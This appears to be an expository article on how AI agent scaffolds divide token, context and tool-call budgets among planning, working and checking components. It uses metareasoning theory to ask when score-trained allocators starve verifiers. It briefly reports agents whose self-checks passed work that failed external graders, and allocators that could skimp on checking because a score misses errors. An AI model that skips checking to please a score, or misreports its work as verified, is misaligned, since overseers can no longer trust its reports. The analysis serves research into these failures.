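# Resource allocation inside AI agent scaffolds and its effect on checking

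## Agent scaffolds and the budgets they divide

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or web search and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. A language model by itself only continues text. The code, prompts and tools that make it act as an agent are called its scaffold, or "harness" in much of the industry's writing. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides a harness into the tools, the guardrails, the management of context (the text the model receives in a given call) and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. Anthropic's developer interface keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold resends the instructions, the tool descriptions and the whole task history each time.

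The simplest scaffolds run one model in one loop. Larger ones assign planning, execution and checking to separate components and need a way to divide the budget among them.

### One repair, from plan to check

In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fixed a bug in Ansible, an open-source tool for managing servers. The bug comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real issues from software repositories. Working as it normally does, the agent found the right file by its second call to the model. It then read tests and supporting files until it made its first edit at call 29, and spent the remaining 21 calls testing and reviewing the patch. The repair took 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one).

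FlowPlan, an add-on to Claude Code, breaks the same repair into stages. The agent first looks at a control-flow graph of the suspect function, a diagram of the paths execution can take through it. It marks the block that seems faulty and writes down how the graph should change, for instance by gaining a new condition. Then it edits the source code. Finally, a program rebuilds the graph from the edited code and compares it with the plan, and the agent stops when the two match. In this run, the agent fixed the bug with 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens.

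Each stage has its own role. A planner breaks a task into steps but does not carry them out. A worker produces the output, here the edited code. A verifier judges whether the work is correct and can accept it, reject it or send it back. In FlowPlan one model plans and edits, and a program makes the comparison; other scaffolds start a separate model instance for each role. A subagent is an instance that another agent starts for part of a task, and the orchestrator is the component that decides which others run, in what order and with what resources. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the manual for this feature of its coding agent Codex, includes a sample team for reviewing code changes. The sample divides the budget in the checker's favour, running the reviewer on GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and the component that looks things up in documentation on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini at medium effort.

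Checking includes any use of the budget meant to find errors, such as running tests or having a worker reread its own output. By this definition, most of the last 21 calls in the ordinary Ansible run were checking, even though the scaffold had no verifier. A verifier can also approve wrong work, which is called a false accept. FlowPlan's comparison can produce one because an edit that faithfully follows a mistaken plan will match that plan. Sepidband and colleagues name locating the fault and planning the whole repair as the main remaining difficulties.

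### Compute, context and tool calls

People count the compute budget in tokens or money. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tokens into the user's input, the model's reasoning, messages between agents, material from outside such as tool results, and the final output. In practice, most tokens come from resending earlier text. Ordinary Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, used an average of 3.7 million tokens per issue, and 98% of them were cache reads, meaning text that the provider had processed in an earlier call and kept. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count.

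That count depends on the number of calls and the amount of text in each. The ordinary Ansible run averaged 54,000 tokens a call and FlowPlan's about 31,000. The fivefold saving therefore came from making a third as many calls, each a little over half the size. A late call also uses more tokens than an early one because it carries a longer history, and checking mostly happens late.

Developers do not agree on what to count. Anthropic's *Task budgets* works through an agent with an allowance of 100,000 tokens that makes three requests:

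| Request | New tool results | New text from the model | Left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 81,000 |

Anthropic counts each piece of text once, however often the scaffold resends it, for a total of 19,000 tokens. Docker Agent adds cached input to the total every time, according to *Budget*, its manual page on spending limits, so the same three requests would use about 36,000 tokens.

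Scaffolds also differ in what happens when a budget runs out. Under Anthropic's task budget, the model receives a running countdown and uses it to pace its work, but it may exceed the budget. A separate hard limit on each response cuts the text off at whatever point it has reached. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap at which a session finishes the request in progress, then pauses until someone raises or removes the cap. Docker ends the run at the next break between turns. A hard stop tends to cut off whatever comes last. If the ordinary Ansible run had hit a limit of 29 calls, it would have ended with an untested edit.

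Context is a limit on how much text the model can hold at once. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit as 400,000 tokens for the version of GPT-5 it studied. According to Anthropic, every added token draws on the model's attention, so problems start before the window is full. As the window fills, a scaffold can compact the history by replacing it with a summary. Compaction frees context but does not restore any of the compute budget. Docker and Anthropic both still count what the agent used earlier, and Docker also counts the compute used to write the summary.

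The third budget limits tool calls, either all of them or one kind. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents one or three points for running code. Running a testing framework used 1 point, and running a plain Python script used 0.3. OpenAI's Codex limits delegation instead. By default, it keeps at most six agent threads open at once, and its subagents cannot start their own subagents. An agent can exhaust this kind of budget while it still has plenty of tokens and an almost empty context.

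### What a fresh context buys

Subagents save space in the orchestrator's context by using tokens in their own. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent works in a separate context window and returns only a summary. Suppose that finding a function requires reading 60,000 tokens of files. If the orchestrator reads them itself, they stay in its context and are included in every later call. If a subagent reads them, the orchestrator receives perhaps a few hundred tokens of findings. Subagents can also improve results. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, Anthropic found that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents raised its score by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

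Using subagents takes extra compute. Each subagent needs its own instructions, starts without most of what the orchestrator has learned, and may have to reread the same files. Its requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. Less resending offsets some of this, but OpenAI states that subagent workflows use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs. Anthropic reduces the overhead by starting two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, without the project's standing instructions. Because a verifier subagent also starts with a fresh context, it judges the work on what the orchestrator passes to it and what it uses its own budget to find out.

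### Four kinds of allocator

The allocator is whatever divides the budget, and the simplest kind is a fixed rule. In Docker Agent, the owner sets limits on money, tokens or working time in a configuration file, either for the whole run or as named pots that particular agents draw on. Agents that list the same pot share it, because Docker reasons that separate copies would let a run multiply its spending by starting more subagents. An owner who wants to reserve some of the budget for checking can give the verifier its own pot, which the workers can't use. This doesn't guarantee any checking, because exhausting any one pot stops the entire run, so a worker can use up its own pot and end the run while the verifier's is still full.

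Claude Code leaves much of the division of the budget to a prompted model. Claude reads a short description of each available subagent, decides when to delegate, and can choose which model the subagent runs on. When it calls the Explore subagent, it also sets a level of thoroughness (quick, medium or very thorough). No fixed share of the budget goes to checking, and a user who rewords the description of a reviewing subagent may change how often it runs. Anthropic reports that Claude is getting better at deciding when to open a fresh context, so these choices depend on training as well as on the prompt.

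A third kind of allocator is a trained policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually implemented as a neural network. Developers commonly train one by reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to label individual choices as good or bad. The network makes many attempts at many tasks, a program gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

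The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes Fugu-Ultra, a commercial orchestrator of this type. For each request, Fugu-Ultra writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step consists of a subtask, the model assigned to it, and a list of the earlier results that model may see. In training, Sakana AI compared the rewards of several workflows for the same question, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was right. The format does not reserve a step for checking; a check happens if the orchestrator writes a subtask that asks for one. Customers do not make that decision, and Sakana AI's product announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, promises that the system handles delegation and verification internally. The lighter model, plain Fugu, assigns no roles and sends each input to a single worker.

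Other trained policies set budgets directly. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) describes a small network that picks one of nine workflows for each question, along with the tools and one of three token allowances for each agent. There are 62,208 combinations before the system rules out the invalid ones, far too many to tune by hand. Learned allocation is the division of resources that results from training an orchestrator on reward.

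Automated search, the remaining kind, changes the scaffold and leaves the model's weights alone. Strands Agents' *Introducing Harness Optimizer*, which presents an open-source tool, compares this to training. The agent attempts tasks and each attempt receives a reward, but an optimiser then rewrites the system prompt instead of adjusting the network. Microsoft offers this approach as a service, now in limited preview. According to its *Agent optimizer overview*, the service scores the existing agent on a set of tasks, generates alternative configurations, scores those on the same tasks and ranks them. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* adds that a developer approves the winner before it ships. Self-tuned allocation is the division of the budget that results when a system revises its own scaffold in this way, based on measured scores.

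Microsoft's optimiser rewrites instructions, reusable procedures and tool descriptions, and it can swap the model. It doesn't set budgets, but its edits can still change how many tokens go to checking. Adding an instruction to run the tests before finishing shifts tokens to checking, as a larger allowance would, and deleting it shifts them away. The choice of score also affects which configuration looks better. In Microsoft's sample results, the recommended configuration raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.80 but lowers the share of individual criteria passed from 83% to 80%.

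### Graders, and what a small share can mean

Both training and search depend on a grader, the program that turns finished work into a score. For SWE-bench, the family of benchmarks behind the Ansible example, the grader applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the software and runs tests specific to that issue. Where no such tests exist, a second language model can grade the work. Microsoft's grader reads the agent's response alongside each criterion and returns a yes or a no. Unlike a verifier, which works during the run and uses up the agent's budget, the grader runs afterwards and uses none of it. The two can disagree badly. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, between 81% and 100% of the attempts that failed SWE-bench's grader had passed the agent's own checks.

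An allocator guided by a score has an incentive to give resources to a check only to the extent that the check raises that score. The central question about learned and self-tuned allocation is whether it therefore starves checking components, meaning that it gives them so little that a different division of the budget would produce better work.

The share of a budget used for checking does not by itself show how careful the checking is. Salim and colleagues followed 30 small programming jobs through ChatDev, a scaffold that imitates a software company, and found that code review used 59.4% of the tokens on average, compared with 8.6% for writing the first version of the code and 2.4% for design. Some of the review tokens went to repairs, because the reviewer and the programmer revise the code as they talk, and some went to sending the full code back and forth. The high share may therefore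 reflect a wasteful procedure as easily as a careful one.

A low figure is just as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues barred agents from running tests or project code and compared the results with unrestricted runs on the same 200 SWE-bench issues. The two commercial agents' resolution rate fell by 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens. An experiment of this size could miss a loss of a few points, and the agents could still reread their work. Still, between 54% and 66% of the commercial agents' cases needed only a single edit, which left little for testing to correct. An allocator could have cut test runs to almost nothing on those issues and lost very little, but the same cut might be a serious mistake on harder ones. Telling these cases apart requires comparing how much the next token would improve the finished work if used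 for checking, planning or doing.

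## The value of one more computation

Rational metareasoning is the theory of how an agent with limited time or computing power should choose what to work out next and when to stop. The agent weighs the time, money or tokens that more thinking would use against the chance that it leads to a better action. I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program's search this way in 1968. AI researchers took up the idea in the 1980s for programs that had to act before they could finish an analysis.

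Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, used medical diagnosis as an example. A program advising a physician can often improve its recommendation by computing for longer, but the patient has to wait. Horvitz therefore divided the value of a computation into an object-related value, which comes from knowing more about the disease and the treatments, and an inference-related value, which reflects the drawbacks of the computing itself, such as the delay. A rough method can have a higher total value than an exact one, because the exact answer may arrive too late to be of much use.

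Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, express this trade-off in formulas. Suppose the quality of an answer after $t$ seconds is $1-e^{-kt}$, which rises quickly and then levels off, and each second of delay reduces the answer's value by $c$. The agent should stop when the quality gained per second falls to $c$, at $t^*=-\ln(c/k)/k$. With $k=0.1$ and $c=0.04$, that is 9.16 seconds, and the answer is worth 0.23 after subtracting the loss from delay. Doubling $c$ cuts the ideal time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02.

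### The formula, applied to a check

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the general theory in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) and related work. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision, minus the cost. The simplest version assumes that the agent will do one more computation and then act. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, call this the myopic value. In symbols:

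$$VOC_1(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\right]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\text{cost}(c)$$

Here $b$ is what the agent believes now, $b'$ is what it will believe after seeing the result of computation $c$, and $U(a)$ is the payoff from action $a$. The first term is the expected payoff of the best action after the computation, and the second is the payoff of the best action without it. The two differ only if some possible result would change which action is best. The full value of computation drops the one-step assumption by letting the agent keep computing after $c$ for as long as that is worthwhile, and it also subtracts the cost of the later steps.

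In a simple example, an agent has finished an answer that is right with probability 0.8 and must decide whether to submit it. Submitting scores +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and withholding scores 0, so submitting has an expected score of 0.6. The agent can first run a verifier whose reports are accurate 70% of the time. An adverse report arrives with probability 0.38 and lowers the chance that the answer is right to 0.63, but submitting still has an expected score of 0.26, which is better than withholding. A favourable report raises the chance to 0.90. The agent submits after either report, so the check has no value even if it uses no resources.

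Small changes to the example give the check some value. If the verifier were 90% accurate, an adverse report would justify withholding the answer, and the check would be worth 0.10. With the original verifier and a loss of 2 for a wrong answer, the check would be worth 0.04. If the agent had a safe fallback answer worth 0.3, the check would be worth 0.014. The fallback matters because a check's value depends on what the agent could do instead. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows by counterexample that ranking computations by a score for each option alone can give the wrong order, because the right order can change with the alternatives. An orchestrator that scores each component's budget request separately can make the same mistake.

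### Checks that pay off only together

Now let the agent buy two independent reports. Both are adverse with probability 0.17, and in that case the answer is more likely wrong than right, with a 42% chance of being right. Withholding it then avoids an expected loss of 0.15. Averaged over all outcomes, the pair of checks is worth about 0.026 before costs, although the first check alone was worth nothing. The same calculation for larger batches gives:

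| Independent reports | Value before costs | Added by the last report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.016 |

A sensible agent would request the second report only if the first was adverse. This plan would use 1.38 checks on average and would be worthwhile as long as the resources used by each check were worth less than about 0.019. After an adverse first report, the second is worth 0.068. But an allocator that values checks one at a time never requests the first, so it never reaches the second.

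Hay and colleagues define the exact solution to this kind of problem using a metalevel decision process. Its states are the results the agent has seen so far. In each state, the agent can either run another computation, which subtracts a fixed amount from its final payoff, or stop and take the action that now looks best. The value of a policy is the expected payoff after these deductions. The optimal policy accounts for any number of further computations, while the myopic policy treats the next computation as the last. Hay and colleagues proved that the optimal policy computes whenever the myopic policy does, but the myopic policy can stop when the optimal policy would continue.

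They also proved that the optimal policy runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the payoff. In the submission example, an agent that knew whether the answer was right would earn 0.8 instead of 0.6, so perfect information is worth 0.2. If each check subtracted 0.01, the optimal policy would run at most 20 checks on average.

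In practice, the one-step shortcut loses more on some problems than on others. Callaway and colleagues tested it on a prediction task that also scored +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for each piece of evidence used, up to 29 pieces. They compared it with a policy that learned, from simulated practice, how to weigh the myopic value, the value of perfect information and the penalty. The learned policy beat the myopic one by 20.3% on average and came within 5.19% of the optimum at every penalty level. The myopic value alone predicted the true value almost perfectly when the penalty was large, but the value of perfect information mattered more when it was small. Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), yet their program used it to beat a standard search method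 soundly at Othello while examining far fewer positions.

The shortcut can undervalue any component whose work becomes useful only after several steps, such as a planner that must finish its plan before anyone can use it. Checks are especially likely to be undervalued because a report matters only if it can overturn a decision, and a better worker's decisions are harder to overturn. If each report is 70% accurate, it takes two adverse reports to reject an answer that is 80% likely to be right, three if the answer is 90% likely to be right, and four at 95%. These counts assume that the reports are independent. If the second verifier always repeats the first one's mistakes, the two together are no more useful than one. The learned policy in Callaway and colleagues' experiment largely corrected the error, so learning does not cause it. But that policy was trained on the true payoff of each decision,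 and a real allocator may have only an imperfect score.

### Dividing time between planning and doing

An agent also has to decide how much of its resources to use on making its later work more efficient. Horvitz and Breese called this the metareasoning-partition problem. In their simplest case, the agent must reach a fixed goal as quickly as possible, and planning shortens the execution. It should keep planning until one more second of planning saves only one second of execution.

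Suppose an agent without a plan needs 23 seconds to reach 90% of full quality, and each second of planning increases its execution speed by half the original speed. Under the formula for this case, the best split is 4.8 seconds of planning and 6.8 seconds of execution, for a total of 11.6 seconds. Planning for more or less time than this would make the whole job take longer.

Shlomo Zilberstein and Stuart Russell studied systems built from several anytime algorithms, which can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. Each algorithm has a performance profile that describes how the quality of its output grows with time and, for some algorithms, how it depends on the quality of the input. A verifier's profile, for example, would depend on how good the worker's draft was. A program can use these profiles to work out in advance the best way to divide any total amount of time among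 the algorithms.

A division of time planned for one total can fail badly if the run ends early. A system that plans to write for eight minutes and then check for two will have done no checking if someone stops it after seven. Zilberstein and Russell proposed running the whole system with a short time limit, then restarting it with a limit that doubles each time. Whenever the interruption comes, the system has an answer from a completed run, including the checking stage, that had at least a quarter of the elapsed time. Doubling wastes computation, but it prevents an early stop from always cutting the component that comes last.

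### The cost of deciding how to think

Deciding what to compute is itself a computation. To make that decision well, an agent must also decide how long to spend on it, then how long to spend on that question, and so on without end. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes two existing replies to this regress. One allows a limited agent to be rational without meeting all the usual norms. The other judges behaviour by whether the deliberation that produced it was rational.

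The regress is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because choosing computations perfectly is often harder than the original task. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, concludes that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than no metareasoning once the computation it uses is counted, while a moderate amount can do better than either.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, measured how hard it is to choose which computations to run. In their first problem, a newspaper company divides computer time among delivery routes in three cities, knowing exactly how much each hour will save in each city. With five hours, the best plan gives three to the first city and two to the second, and saves 2.5. With six hours, the best plan gives all six to the third city and saves 4. One extra hour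 changes the entire division, so an allocator can't always build a good plan by adding hours to the previous one.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes easy if each additional hour always adds no more than the one before. They point out that real algorithms often fail to meet this condition, for example when they start with a set-up phase that improves nothing. The checks in the table above don't meet it either, since the first adds nothing and the second adds 0.026.

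Uncertainty about results also makes it harder to choose a test. In a second example, a robot can dig at one of three sites, which may hold gold worth 5, silver worth 3 and copper worth 2, respectively. It has time for only two tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper could no longer change its choice. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing the best first test is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even when each option allows at most one test.

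These results concern the worst case, and most scaffolds are small. There are only 66 ways to divide ten units of budget among a planner, a worker and a verifier, and a computer can quickly compare them all if the designer knows what each would achieve. The practical obstacle is that the designer has to estimate the performance curves from noisy runs, and the curves change with the task and the model.

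Horvitz and Breese stopped the regress by solving the division problem beforehand, so the running agent only has to put a few numbers into a formula. The time this takes enters the calculation as a constant, a hundredth of a second in one of their examples. This works as long as the formula describes the task reasonably well.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed a different standard. They argued that asking for the best computation before each decision sets a target that no program can meet, because finding that computation takes time as well. Designers control programs, so the standard should apply to programs. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded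 Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, write this as

$$P_{opt}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{P\in\mathcal{P}_M}V(f(P,M),E,U)$$

where $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{P}_M$ the set of programs it can run, $f(P,M)$ the behaviour that results from running $P$ on it, $E$ the environment, $U$ the measure of performance and $V$ its expected value. By this standard, a scaffold that always runs the test suite exactly once could be the best available, even though on many tasks it tests too much or too little. A more careful allocator might use up more tokens in deciding than it saved.

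The regress does not disappear, because the designer still has to decide how long to search for a good program. But the designer searches once, and every later run benefits. Training an orchestrator on reward and searching automatically for a better scaffold both fit this approach, because they compare whole ways of working and can credit a pair of checks that would each look useless alone. Their results depend on the $E$ and $U$ they use, and a score that misses errors is a faulty $U$.

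### Metareasoning in language models

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward. For a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, a piece of written reasoning $z$ earned

$$\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\, l(z)$$

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The last term penalizes the reasoning's length $l(z)$, at a rate set by $\gamma$. De Sabbata and colleagues sampled four pieces of reasoning per question and trained the model on those that scored at or above the average for that question.

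The experiments used two small models from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with a method that rewarded only correct answers, this method produced 23–32% fewer tokens with slightly higher average accuracy. The models also shortened their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones. Because the reward covers a whole piece of reasoning, two checks within that piece can earn credit jointly. Computing the reward requires the correct answer, so it can guide training, but a running agent can't use it to decide whether to check again.

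*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) applies metareasoning to a running agent without any training. In its scaffold, a controller does the orchestrator's job in four stages. It assesses what the workers have produced, proposes next steps, evaluates which is worth the computation it would use, and dispatches the chosen work. If a proof depends on one doubtful lemma, for example, the controller may have that lemma checked instead of starting a new proof. The model judges value in words rather than calculating it. The scaffold withholds the remaining budget from the proposing stage so that promising options are still considered even if they need a lot of computation. The controller's calls count against the same budget as the workers' calls, so the results account for the computation used to decide what to do next.

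Dahal and colleagues compared this scaffold with direct control, which used the same workers but chose each action in a single call from the full history. They tested three frontier models on four benchmarks covering proofs, visual puzzles, long chains of reasoning and rebuilding programs from scratch. At the largest budgets, the four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, and its average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. With GPT-5.5 on the program-rebuilding benchmark, the four-stage controller passed 71.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 63.7% for direct control and 58.0% for Codex.

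The extra deliberation did not always help at smaller budgets. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls per program, the controller scored 56.6% and direct control scored 62.7%. At 1,200 calls, the controller scored 67.2% and direct control 65.3%. The controller used most or all of its calls with every model, whereas direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls on the same benchmark. Stopping early is consistent with an agent judging one step at a time, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. It changed the stages, the memory and the way the agent summarised its progress all at once, so it can't show which of them helped.

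More checking could also do harm. On the chess problems in one benchmark, the controller did worse than direct control, and a first look at the runs suggested that further checking had unsettled answers that were already correct. The formula for the value of computation excludes this harm because it assumes that the agent weighs each report correctly. In the submission example, an agent that withheld its answer after any adverse report would earn 0.5 instead of 0.6. For that agent, a single check is worth −0.1 even before counting the computation it uses, so an allocator would be right to refuse it.

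### When to check a stored memory

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies agents that keep facts between sessions. Suppose an agent stored a customer's address sixty days ago. It can reasonably send routine documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, but a mistake would do more harm in the second.

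They worked out exactly when one check is worth buying. Let $p$ be the probability that the stored fact is wrong, $\theta$ the loss from acting on a wrong fact and $\kappa$ the loss from declining to act. A confirming check lowers the probability of error to $p^+$, and a refuting check raises it to $p^-$. The check can have value only if

$$\kappa/p^- < \theta < \kappa/p^+$$

If the loss from a mistake is below this range, the agent would act even after a refuting report, and if it is above the range, the agent would decline even after a confirming one. With a 20% chance of error and a check that is 70% accurate, the range runs from 2.7 to 10.3 times the loss from declining. The loss from running the check narrows the range, and in this case eliminates it once that loss exceeds about a third of the loss from declining.

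The submission example falls just below the range. Compared with the best outcome, submitting a wrong answer loses 2 and withholding loses 1, so $\theta$ is only twice $\kappa$. Two checks can still be worth running there, because the thresholds apply to a single check. An agent facing very high stakes may be right to skip an unreliable check, as long as it also declines to act, and its verifier is then not starved even though it receives no resources. A perfectly reliable check has no upper threshold if it costs less than $(1-p)\kappa$.

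Wang and colleagues built these ideas into a gate between an agent's plan and its actions. For each action with outside consequences, the gate lists the stored facts the action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs checks as long as they seem worth the resources. They tested it on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change device settings. The gate used 33.9% fewer resources on checks than a version that chose its checks in advance, and neither let a harmful action through. A policy of checking everything and then going ahead, without weighing the remaining risk, used more resources and let harmful actions through in 23.67% of cases. In a second environment, AppWorld, a simplified version of the gate reduced the resources used for checking by 21.3%, but the agents completed 28.0% of tasks instead of 30.5%. That test had only 100 tasks,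 too few to settle whether this difference in completion was real.

The gate normally estimates the value of one check at a time. If no single check seems worthwhile, it evaluates pairs. On the cases Wang and colleagues used for tuning, switching off this second step reduced the share of safe actions that went ahead from 100% to 17.0%. Average use of checks fell from 1.213 to 0.059 cost units per case. No harmful actions went ahead with either setting, because the gate blocks any action whose safety is uncertain. In a scaffold that submits its work by default, skipping these checks would lead to errors instead of refusals.

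A separate test compared the one-step rule, without the search for pairs, with an exact planner on 2,000 constructed cases. The planner used more than one check in 38.35% of cases, against 6.8% for the one-step rule, yet it used about a third fewer resources on checking. The planner let through slightly more harmful actions, 1.7% against 1.2%, but did better on the combined measure of losses and resources used for checking. This is probably because it could combine checks that each used few resources, while the one-step rule needed a single check strong enough to change the decision alone. An allocator can therefore undervalue combinations of checks and still use too many resources on checking overall.

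## When a component is starved and when it is merely small

Whether an allocator gives a checker too little depends on the best way to divide the budget. Suppose a scaffold divides a budget $B$ among several components, and giving component $i$ an amount $x_i$ adds $f_i(x_i)$ to the quality of the finished work. The best division maximizes the total $\sum_i f_i(x_i)$ subject to $\sum_i x_i \le B$.

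A component's marginal return is how much its next unit of budget would improve the result. If a thousand tokens would do more good in the verifier than in the worker, moving them from the worker to the verifier improves the result. An allocator can keep making such moves until every funded component has the same marginal return. A component should get nothing if even its first unit would improve the result by less than that. Horvitz and Breese apply the same rule to two components when they advise planning until one more second of planning saves only one second of execution.

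The rule is reliable only when returns diminish, meaning that each unit buys no more than the one before it. A convenient curve with this property is

$$f(x)=a(1-e^{-bx})$$

Here $a$ is the most the component can ever contribute, and $b$ sets how quickly it approaches that ceiling. The marginal return is $abe^{-bx}$, which starts at $ab$ and shrinks as the component's budget grows. Setting it equal to a common value $\lambda$ and solving for $x$ gives each component's amount:

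$$x_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{b_i}\ln\frac{a_i b_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

The value $\lambda$ is the minimum return that each additional unit must bring. If $\lambda$ is too high, the amounts add up to less than $B$, and if it is too low, they add up to more, so a program can quickly find the right value. A component whose first-unit return $a_ib_i$ is below $\lambda$ gets nothing.

A component is merely small if it receives little but another unit of resources would improve true quality no more there than elsewhere. It is unfunded if it receives nothing, which may also be correct. It is starved if it receives less than it would under the allocation that maximises true quality, which is always a mistake. A component can be starved even with half the budget, because the definition doesn't depend on the size of its share.

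### A worker and a check

Take a worker with $a=0.9$ and $b=2$, and a check with $a=0.3$ and $b=1$. The worker's first unit returns quality at a rate of 1.8 and the check's at 0.3. The worker's return stays above 0.3 until it has received about 0.90, so with any smaller budget the check should get nothing. Larger budgets divide as follows:

| Total budget | Worker | Check | Check's share |
|---|---|---|---|
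| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 27% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 47% |
| 6 | 2.60 | 3.40 | 57% |

With a budget of 1.5, the worker and the check both end up with a marginal return of about 0.20, and total quality is 0.899. With a budget of 6, the check gets more than half, although it contributes only about a quarter of the quality. The worker is already so close to its ceiling that giving it a larger share would add little quality.

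Now suppose the budget is 1.5 and the allocator underestimates the check's $a$ as 0.1, perhaps because it learned from a score that registered only a third of the check's benefit. It applies the rule correctly to its mistaken curves and gives the check about 0.04, and true quality falls to about 0.863. The estimated returns are equal, so the allocator changes nothing, but the check's next unit would actually add three times as much quality as the worker's. If the estimate were below about 0.09, the allocator would give the check nothing and quality would be 0.855. The check would then be starved, whereas in the first row of the table, where the budget is smaller, it gets nothing but is not starved.

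A small experiment could reveal the mistake. Moving 0.1 from the worker to the check raises true quality by 0.017 when the check is starved, but lowers it by 0.003 when the division is already the best one.

Always giving the check a generous share isn't safe either, because it can starve the worker. An even split of the 1.5 gives a quality of 0.857, slightly worse than nearly eliminating the check.

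### ZEBRA: estimating the curves before a run

The arithmetic is simple once an allocator has the curves, but a real scaffold has to estimate them. In *ZEBRA*, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) had a language model estimate the curves and an ordinary program solve for the division. Their scaffold wrote code in four phases: planning, breaking the plan into subtasks, implementing them, and refining the code in up to three rounds of review and revision. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini did the first three phases, and the more expensive GPT-4o did the refining. The reviewer compared the code with the task description without seeing any test results.

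Before each run, GPT-4o estimated how many tokens each phase would need to reach about 50% and about 90% of its potential quality. It also rated how critical the phase was on a scale from 0 to 1, which served as $a$. The program derived $b$ from the two token estimates, converted tokens to dollars and calculated how to divide the budget among the phases.

Adding up the phases' contributions assumes that they are independent. As an alternative, Hamri and Talgam-Cohen multiplied them, on the view that one bad phase can spoil the whole result:

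$$\prod_i\left(1-a_ie^{-b_ix_i}\right)$$

A phase with no budget still contributes a factor of $1-a_i$, so the program can give it nothing without making the product zero. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which the same method solves, with $a_ib_i/(1-a_i)$ as the first-unit return. For the example above, the product would give the worker 1.06 instead of 1.10 and the check 0.44 instead of 0.40.

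Hamri and Talgam-Cohen use "starved" in their derivations for a phase that gets nothing because its first dollar would buy too little. Under the definitions above, that phase is unfunded rather than starved, and giving it nothing is the right decision if the curves are accurate.

Tests of the method used 50 easy, 50 medium and 50 hard programming problems from APPS, a set of coding challenges. Each allocator attempted each problem 15 times, with a budget of either 50% or 80% of what the scaffold used on that problem without a limit. For comparison, GPT-4o divided the same budget directly, without curves or a solver.

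At half the usual budget, the product version kept 94.4% of the unconstrained score, the sum version kept 92.0%, and GPT-4o's own division kept 88.1%. At 80% of the usual budget, they kept 97.5%, 98.1% and 94.3%, respectively. The differences on easy problems were too small to be significant at either budget. At half budget, the product version raised the average score from 0.483 to 0.551 on medium problems and from 0.096 to 0.130 on hard ones.

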